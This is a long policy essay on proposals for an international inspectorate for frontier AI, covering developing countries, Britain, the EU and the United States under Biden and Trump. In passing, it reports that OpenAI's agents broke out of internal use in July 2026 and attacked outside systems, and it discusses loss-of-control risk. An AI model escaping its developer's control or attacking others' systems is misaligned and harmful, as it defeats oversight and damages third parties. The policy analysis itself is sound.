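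Developing countries also want to be able to check AI for themselves. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told ministers at the same session that most of their countries could not yet test, audit or govern these systems on their own terms. She gave an example from Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics was told, through machine translation, that the drip contained insecticides. Inspectors who tested a model only in English would miss such errors, so an agency would need testers in many countries to protect everyone.

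Developing states also ask for votes. Tony Oweke, who represented the 134-country bloc in the UN's AI negotiations, wrote for CFR that the bloc had wanted governments to give the Scientific Panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any such channel. The panel only reviews research, so the bloc would surely ask for more influence over an agency that could send in inspectors. An equal vote would make an agency fairer, but it could put off the United States and China, which would face most of the inspections and could easily be outvoted on them.

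### New Delhi and Bridgetown

India hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South in February 2026. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about access. It mentions a charter for spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and shared tools for making AI trustworthy, all described as voluntary. On security, it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not propose an agency.

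Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries had backed the declaration and that critics found it too generic to protect the public. India's list of supporters later grew to 90 states, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States and China both signed, in the same month that the United States voted against the members of the UN's Scientific Panel. Signing was easy because the declaration imposes no obligations, so the long list is poor evidence of agreement on how to control AI.

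The summit in Barbados on 23 November was explicitly about safety. Global Issues reported that its organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda. According to Tan, more than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also wanted stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks. They proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

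The safety summit asked mainly for investment, which matters for safety because a government without the training and computing power to test a model has to believe whatever its developer says. Mottley argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, since a country unable to understand and regulate AI could not protect its people. However, an investment programme does little about a model that escapes its developer's control in California. At the summit, Guterres requested a risk framework with independent oversight. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework as "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

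### Why some small states want stronger controls

Small states have little to lose from limits on frontier AI because they were never going to build it, but its failures can still harm them. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July, the targets included an AI company with its own specialists, and a bank on a small island would be much less prepared.

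In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that an AI laboratory should pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government shut off a laboratory's models in an emergency, and insisted that it be "a condition of the sale".

A kill switch controlled by the buyer is a restriction, but it would belong to a national government and would need no international agency. It also would not stop an attack from outside, because an agent could attack Barbados even if its developer had no customers there. Compensation would at least cover such an attack, if someone could prove whose agent was responsible. The evidence would usually be in the company's own records, which a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little chance of seeing unless an international investigator can demand them.

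Several developing countries have asked for something closer to that. Ramaphosa signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched and which was published on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

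Five of the first twenty states to sign belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that after the Barbados summit, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that it had heeded the call.

The signatories endorsed less than an IAEA for AI. The word "explore" commits them only to a discussion, and an institution could "enable verification" by giving governments methods for checking one another, without having inspectors of its own. Their position is still much closer to inspection than anything in the Group of 77's statements, and it shows that developing countries do not share a single view of an agency. Two early signatories, South Africa and Kazakhstan, have direct experience of the nuclear system. South Africa dismantled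 its own bombs before it joined the NPT, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory.

Kenya and South Africa have also signed China's agreement. They can get training and technology from one institution and support controls through another, and nobody currently requires them to choose between the two.

### Could inspection buy access?

A common reply to the inequality objection is that an agency could offer countries access to AI in exchange for inspections, as the nuclear system tried to do with nuclear technology. Under that system, a state without nuclear weapons that accepted IAEA inspectors also got help with its reactors. This trade would be harder to arrange for AI because the computers most worth inspecting are in the United States and China, which need no help, while the countries that want help have few computers to inspect.

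Developing countries could offer to host large training runs only if inspectors are allowed in, which would leave companies fewer places to escape regulation. They could also agree to buy only models that had passed inspection. A laboratory would lose little business if one small country refused its uninspected models, but the loss would be serious if a hundred countries did. The trade would best suit countries such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which want their own large data centres and so would have something to inspect.

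Current proposals mostly offer either access or controls, and few make one depend on the other.

| Proposal | Access it offers | Checks it involves | Access depends on checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | Monitoring of companies and data centres | Yes, for the chips |
| Norway and Finland's call | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Independent evaluation, and possibly an institution that enables verification | No |
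| UN advisory body's 2024 report | A fund and training centres | None for now | No, though it suggested a bargain for a future agreement |
| Guterres's Global Fund | Skills, data and computing power | None | No |
| China's organisation | Training, technology and joint projects | None | No |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Investment in AI capacity | None | No |

Belfield, a researcher, proposes the only scheme in the table that includes the trade, and no government backs it. Among the governments' texts, the Norwegian and Finnish call comes closest. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for all regions to have access to expertise and evaluation. But that access would mainly help countries check AI, while the Group of 77 also wants to build it.

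The Group might not welcome a conditional offer anyway. It has asked for access that is "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory", and could regard inspection as one more barrier, especially if the chips came from the countries that now restrict them. Much would depend on whether the computing power or the inspectors came first. A country that received the computing power first would have less need to trust the other side's promises.

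Having the agreement expire every five years unless its members renewed it would also help, because developing countries could refuse to renew if the promised chips or funds had not arrived. The NPT's non-nuclear members had similar leverage in 1995 but gave it up by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

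## The United Kingdom and the European Union

In June 2023 it seemed that the British government might be the first to propose an IAEA for AI. Before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak flew to Washington that month, British newspapers reported that he was considering an international AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, as well as a joint research laboratory like CERN. On 12 June, the day Guterres spoke favourably of an agency, Sunak told a London technology conference that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

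The reports gave few details of what the London authority could do, and Sunak never published a plan for one. Such an authority would have been hard to reconcile with his domestic policy. In March 2023 his government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law, an approach it called "context-based, proportionate and adaptable". The government was unlikely to give foreign inspectors powers over AI companies that it would not give its own officials.

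By 18 July the idea had already faded. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly told the Council that the gains to humanity "will surely be immense". He said governments urgently needed to shape the global governance of AI, but he offered them only a summit in Britain that autumn.

### What Bletchley produced

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a scientific report on what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Sunak had said before the summit that the IPCC inspired the idea. A team led by Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The report assesses the science,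 as the UN's Scientific Panel now does.

Sunak's most original contribution was at the national level, where he turned a £100 million government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body set up to test frontier models. He argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that states should help test models before and after release.

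The institute had no legal right to examine companies' models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had still not given it access to their models before release. Access improved later that year, when British and American testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A company could still refuse access, which a state with an IAEA safeguards agreement cannot lawfully do.

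The Bletchley summit therefore produced much less than the authority newspapers had described in June. But China signed the declaration, and it probably would not have if Sunak had asked it to admit inspectors. The institute also opened immediately, whereas the UN advisory body expected international inspections to take years to set up.

### A network of national institutes

Other countries set up institutes like Britain's, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

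Each institute in the network negotiates its own access with companies and tests models under its own country's rules. The institutes compare methods and sometimes test the same model together. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. An international inspectorate would have the same problem. If two teams of inspectors can get different scores for the same model, a company that fails a test will dispute the result.

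The network has some advantages over an agency. It needs no treaty, its members already employ people who can test frontier models, and a company may trust its own government with secrets it would not show an international body. An agency could also grow out of the network, which is how Belfield expects one to form.

The network's main weakness is that no member can check another's work. If the American institute told the others that a model was safe, they could ask for the evidence but could not demand the model itself. China is not a member. The network can help governments agree on tests when they already trust one another, whereas the IAEA's inspections matter most between governments that lack that trust.

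The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" and "institutes" from the title. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the network develops ways to measure AI and has never had the power to act on its members' findings.

### Labour's delayed law and the Paris refusal

The Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law could have given the institute the right of access it lacked, but the government kept postponing it. In September 2026 officials were still only threatening to legislate if AI developers did not give Britain full visibility of new models, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

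In February 2025, Britain declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States did not. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. It denied that it was following the United States' lead.

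The statement's text makes that explanation plausible. France had widened the summit's subject from safety to jobs, investment and the environment, and the statement contained little about dangerous models. It also did not provide for inspections, so Britain's refusal to sign is not evidence that it opposed them. The government may have wanted a stronger text on security, but it did not publish one. A few days later it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

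In July 2026, towards the end of Keir Starmer's government, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper returned to the nuclear comparison. The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) previewed a speech in which she would say that AI might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She recalled that countries had agreed on nuclear controls only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and argued that governments should make rules for AI before a disaster. She did not propose an inspectorate. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* noted that she also expected less help from Washington.

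### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer on 20 July, made AI the main subject of his first visit to the UN as prime minister. He told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the skills of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 22 September he told the General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said these would give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for the technology's risks, and would ensure that companies developed it safely.

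Burnham asked for common standards and disclosure. He also spoke of "access", which could mean inspection, but he did not say who would have it or whether a company could refuse. He chose to seek an agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech, so Britain was deepening its ties with one of the parties while acting as broker.

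Burnham became more specific after AI tools apparently helped attackers break into computer systems at Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November. On 29 November the AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also called current safety methods significantly limited and said there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, in an exchange that Byrne transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

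That afternoon his office named the agreement he wanted the "Manchester Compact", after the city where he will host the G20 summit in November 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
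- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but Burnham only asked companies to cooperate. He offered them and other countries the institute's help with evaluating models. If many countries accepted, the British institute would become something like a shared testing service, but its access would still depend on the companies' consent.

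The G20 suits a broker because the United States and China both belong to it, along with India, Brazil and the EU. It has no treaty or inspectors, cannot bind its members, and normally works by consensus. But at their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, one of the treaty-free bodies that the UN advisers considered as models for AI. A similar board for AI would still rely on governments to report honestly, and Burnham has not proposed one.

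Burnham has little time. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister said on 27 November that the government would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the group's summit in Miami. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggested that the timetable could shift dramatically. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. But Trump had rejected global control of AI hours before Burnham first presented his plan to the General Assembly.

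The clearest British call for an agency came from outside the government. In September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for a new international AI safety agency.

### What the EU wants for the world and what it has built at home

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, made her first major proposal on 13 September 2023, in her annual address to the European Parliament. She quoted with approval a warning by AI scientists and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the body she proposed would have no power over governments or companies. It would resemble the IPCC, with scientists, companies and independent experts advising governments on AI's risks and benefits.

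At Bletchley she went a little further, asking for globally accepted safety standards, a procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident, and an international system of alerts. She did not ask for inspectors, though incident reports would give them a starting point.

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote an open letter asking von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to call a global summit on very powerful AI. The summit would agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems. The Parliament does not appear to have endorsed an international inspectorate since. Its main concern was the AI Act, and in June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28 for a version that added duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

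The Act that resulted, which came into force in August 2024, gives the Commission much stronger powers than von der Leyen has sought for any world body. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary by examining its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The EU has therefore given its own regulator the powers of inspection and restriction, the two most powerful of the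 five functions.

Supporters of the Act expect its influence to reach far beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". Companies want to sell to some 450 million Europeans, and often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rules, as many did with the EU's privacy law.

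The argument is stronger for safety testing than for most AI rules. A company can make its chatbot follow different speech rules in each country, but it normally trains one frontier model and sells it everywhere. If European law makes the company test whether that model can help someone make biological weapons, buyers in Kenya benefit from the test too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act, but Meta refused.

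But a company can also delay a model's release in Europe or withhold it entirely, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images. The Act also largely fails to cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke out in July 2026. It does not apply to a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe. It also gives governments outside the EU no right to see what the AI Office has found, so they would have to trust the EU much as they now have to trust the United States.

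The nuclear system offers a way to link EU and international oversight. The EU and its predecessors have had their own nuclear inspectors under the Euratom Treaty since the late 1950s. The IAEA has worked alongside them since the 1970s, using their findings while keeping the right to verify for itself. An international AI agency could work with the EU's AI Office in the same way. It would then need fewer inspectors in Europe, and the Commission would have less reason to see it as a rival.

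### France's changes of direction

France has often disagreed with the Commission on AI. In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the models underlying systems such as ChatGPT. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. President Emmanuel Macron worried that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France also had a promising developer, Mistral AI. The Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final Act included them.

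Some of France's own advisers wanted far more at the international level. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot, recommended a World AI Organization that would evaluate AI systems and set limits for them. This is among the strongest proposals by an official advisory group in Europe. Macron then made Bouverot his envoy for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit did not create the organisation. There he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across Europe.

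By September 2026 Macron's government was treating loss of control as a matter for the Security Council. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France used its presidency of the Council that month to call the meeting where Altman and Amodei spoke. This was a considerable change for a government that had resisted binding rules for these models three years before. Yet France did not sign the European-led appeal published two days before the meeting.

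### The appeal of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, alongside leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Eight of those countries belong to the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other European signatories were Iceland, Norway and Moldova, plus Türkiye if it is counted as European. Canada's Mark Carney and Australia's Anthony Albanese also signed.

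Roytburg's description of the signatories as "more than 20 mostly European countries" is roughly right for an appeal that was still gaining signatures, but it gives a misleading impression of EU unity. Nineteen of the 27 member states, most importantly France, had not signed at the start.

Roytburg also reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures", but the text is more ambiguous. The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", without saying who would make the testing mandatory, so a company's own policy might meet the request. They ask governments only to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region gain access to trusted evaluation.

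The appeal mentions verification but doesn't use the word "agency" or refer to the IAEA. Here too the coverage went further than the leaders, who wrote only "enable verification". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a possible body that would "verify compliance" and supervise frontier models.

Despite these limits, no earlier statement by so many governments had come as close to proposing an inspectorate. The UN's 2025 resolution contained no provisions for verification. Germany had joined France in resisting binding rules in 2023 but was now asking for mandatory tests.

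Burnham's decision not to sign drew criticism at home. Darren Jones, a former minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government wanted to stay close to the United States partly because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. If he is right, the access that makes Britain good at testing AI also discourages it from supporting an international right to test. Burnham replied that his G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's.

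He has since moved closer to the Norwegians. On 12 November the two countries agreed to share testing methods and look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations. Three days earlier, Britain and France had joined Norway, Finland and five other governments in a declaration in Paris, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cited the September appeal as groundwork for the declaration, which suggests that France did not reject the appeal's aims, even though it had not joined it.

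| | Norwegian and Finnish appeal, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | 20 countries at first, and the Commission | Nine governments and nine companies | Britain |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | A common framework for evaluating models | Standards that the AI Security Institute will propose |
| Who checks developers | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | National authorities and independent evaluators | Independent experts |
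| Incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share reports and alerts | Developers report quickly |
| New international body | States should explore one | None | None |

The Paris Declaration is the most detailed of the three. Its company signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Google, Meta and the European Commission did not sign. The Commission is the only body in Europe that can already fine a developer for refusing an evaluation.

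The Paris signatories retreated from the September appeal on international oversight. They kept the word "verification" but gave oversight to "competent national authorities", and on incidents they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" might help. Five of the nine governments were original signatories of the appeal and had not withdrawn their support for an international institution, but the text that Britain, France and the companies could accept did not include one.

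Four days after the Paris meeting, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Xinhua's account is mostly about competitiveness. Von der Leyen, who had signed the appeal in September, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion.

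European leaders can want both more computing power and stricter controls on it without contradiction. Judging by the sums, though, they are putting most of their effort into computing power, and no European government has offered money or a draft treaty for the institution that the appeal asked states to explore. They also give up little by supporting inspections while nearly all the largest training runs take place in the United States and China. If the gigafactories succeed, there would be sites to inspect in Europe as well, and governments that asked for verification in 2026 would have to decide whether to let inspectors in.

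## The United States from Biden to Trump

European leaders want independent experts to check frontier AI companies. Outside China, nearly all of those companies are American, so no government's consent matters more than that of the United States. President Joe Biden's administration worked with other countries on AI safety but never offered to admit international inspectors. Donald Trump's administration has rejected global governance of AI altogether.

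### Biden's voluntary approach

On 21 July 2023, three days after the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The companies promised to protect model weights from theft, share information about risks with governments and one another, and test their systems before release, partly with outside experts.

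Biden made part of this compulsory in an executive order that October. Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and the results of safety tests. Unlike a state's declarations to the IAEA, these reports went only to the companies' own government, which did not have to share them. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

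Abroad, the administration worked mainly through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Under its Hiroshima Process, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the day Biden signed his order. Under the code, companies should look for risks throughout a model's life, use independent testing and report incidents. The code is voluntary, and companies describe their own compliance in a questionnaire.

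The United States also initiated the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which was adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024 and co-sponsored by more than 120 states, including China. It encourages countries to develop compatible safeguards and standards, to help poorer countries share in AI's benefits, and to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It covers only civilian AI. It sets no test or risk threshold, so an inspector would have no definite standard to check against.

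The Biden administration went furthest on testing. It created an American AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their models before and after release. That November, the administration hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes.

No senior Biden official appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected an IAEA-style agency. In negotiations, the administration seemed to lean towards rejection, since its confidential paper of April 2024 called even new panels and funds premature. But five months later the United States accepted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a new panel, so its objection to new bodies was not absolute. The administration also took the danger seriously, signing the Bletchley Declaration and, in December 2024, convening the Security Council meeting on AI at which LeCun spoke.

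In its last days in office, the Biden administration came close to copying the nuclear bargain of technology in exchange for inspection, though without an international agency. It issued export rules that let about eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and largely barred sales to China and Russia. Data centre operators in the middle group could apply for more chips if they met security conditions and agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. All the inspectors would have been American, and the United States itself would not have been inspected. The rules also created the kind of two-tier system that developing countries dislike in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

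### How Trump's objection hardened

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025) and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He did not reject international rules as such, but wanted them to encourage AI instead of strangling it, and said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

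That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance". One of its aims is to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". This suggests that Washington still meant to take part in those bodies, since it could hardly counter Chinese influence from outside them. The plan criticises many of them for favouring burdensome rules and recommends that American diplomats argue for lighter ones.

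Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, noted the change of tone from earlier American statements. The United States then told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and conflicted with the president's policy.

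In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios shortened the message to "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The same month, the United States voted against the members of the UN's Scientific Panel in a recorded vote. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He renamed the technology "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

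### Four arguments against global control

The administration's texts combine four arguments, which would count to different degrees against an agency that could inspect AI projects but not stop them.

| Argument | Who made it | Would it rule out inspectors who cannot stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Kratsios, Trump | Not if the United States consented to them |
| Growth | Vance, Kratsios, Trump | Only if inspections caused long delays |
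| Rivalry with China | Vance, the Action Plan, Trump | Only if China could cheat or inspectors leaked secrets |
| Disbelief in the risk | Kratsios, Trump | Yes, because inspectors would have no danger to look for |

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "so it must be local". He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". This sovereignty objection is serious against a body that could forbid a training run, but weaker against inspections that a state has agreed to. Since 1980, the United States has let the IAEA choose civilian nuclear sites to inspect from an American list, which leaves out anything important to national security.

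The administration's Action Plan also says the United States must drive the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world". Kratsios presented this as a way for other countries to gain sovereignty, saying of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." He announced loans for developing countries that import American AI and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them use it.

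The buyers would benefit from controlling their own data, but they would still depend on chips that Washington could stop selling, and they would have no say in how American companies trained the models. The offer resembles the promotional half of the IAEA's work, except that one country would run it.

Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Kratsios drew almost the opposite lesson from nuclear history to Altman's, warning that AI must not become what nuclear power was for decades, a source of abundance that people abandoned out of fear. He also argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

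Nuclear power is a poor example for this purpose. Construction stalled in the United States mainly because of rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand, and stricter national licensing after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. IAEA inspectors do not license reactors, and they arguably helped American manufacturers, because safeguards made it safer for Washington to approve reactor sales abroad. Kratsios's warning therefore applies better to a licensing authority, like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023, than to an inspectorate.

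Inspections would also be cheap by the industry's standards. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly half a billion dollars a year. According to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than a thousand times as much. Delaying a model's release would cost them far more than the inspectors' salaries would, particularly if a competitor released first.

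**Rivalry with China.** In Paris, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and that the administration would "block such efforts, full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Trump told the Assembly that whoever wins at superintelligence "wins", and the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

The leader in such a race has good reasons to keep inspectors out, since they might pass its secrets to its rival and it would lose the most from a slowdown. But the United States was also ahead in nuclear technology in 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the General Assembly. Any worry that China would cheat is a reason to want good inspections there. The administration has also let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China, so it evidently does not consider every concession to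 its rival too dangerous.

**Disbelief in the risk.** At the Security Council, Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations", alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism". Trump said that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, pointed out that the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to did not predict this. Even if it had, a mistake about the climate would be little evidence about whether people can control AI.

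The day before Trump spoke, the UN's Scientific Panel responded to the attack on Hugging Face with a brief on AI agents and loss of control. According to Borenstein, the panel warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought Trump had treated the danger as a "nonissue" and Guterres had treated it like a science-fiction film. He wanted a debate about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

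This argument matters most, because a government that sees no danger has no reason to accept even small burdens. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also links the administration's opposition to global rules with its scepticism about large-scale risks. But the administration doubts fewer risks than its speeches suggest. The Action Plan includes research on controlling AI, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity. Kratsios himself told the Council that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence. Inspectors who tested only whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be looking for a danger that the administration recognises.

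### Trump's plan to enforce the biological weapons ban

Trump himself proposed an international verification system in September 2025, the day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He ended the speech with a call for national sovereignty, according to the United Nations (2025).

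The proposal was a surprise because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the United States is partly responsible for that. Countries had spent years drafting an inspection system when George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. AI laboratories could raise the same objections to inspections.

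Trump proposed using AI to check for weapons programmes. An AI system might search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of one, without anyone entering an American AI laboratory. He did not say who would run the system or what would happen if it detected a suspected programme. Other governments would also have to trust the model, which would be difficult if it were American and they could not examine it.

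Trump could therefore make this proposal and still refuse an agency to inspect AI. But the proposal shows that he sees value in checking whether other countries obey a treaty, and that he does not rule out a role for the UN.

### Washington's control over its own companies

The administration's treatment of American AI companies in 2026 is harder to reconcile with its speeches. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing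 System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

The US government has therefore used powers of inspection and restriction over American laboratories that OpenAI had wanted to give an international authority. Early access for 30 days is a form of inspection, even if companies agree to it, and forcing a company to withdraw a model is a restriction.

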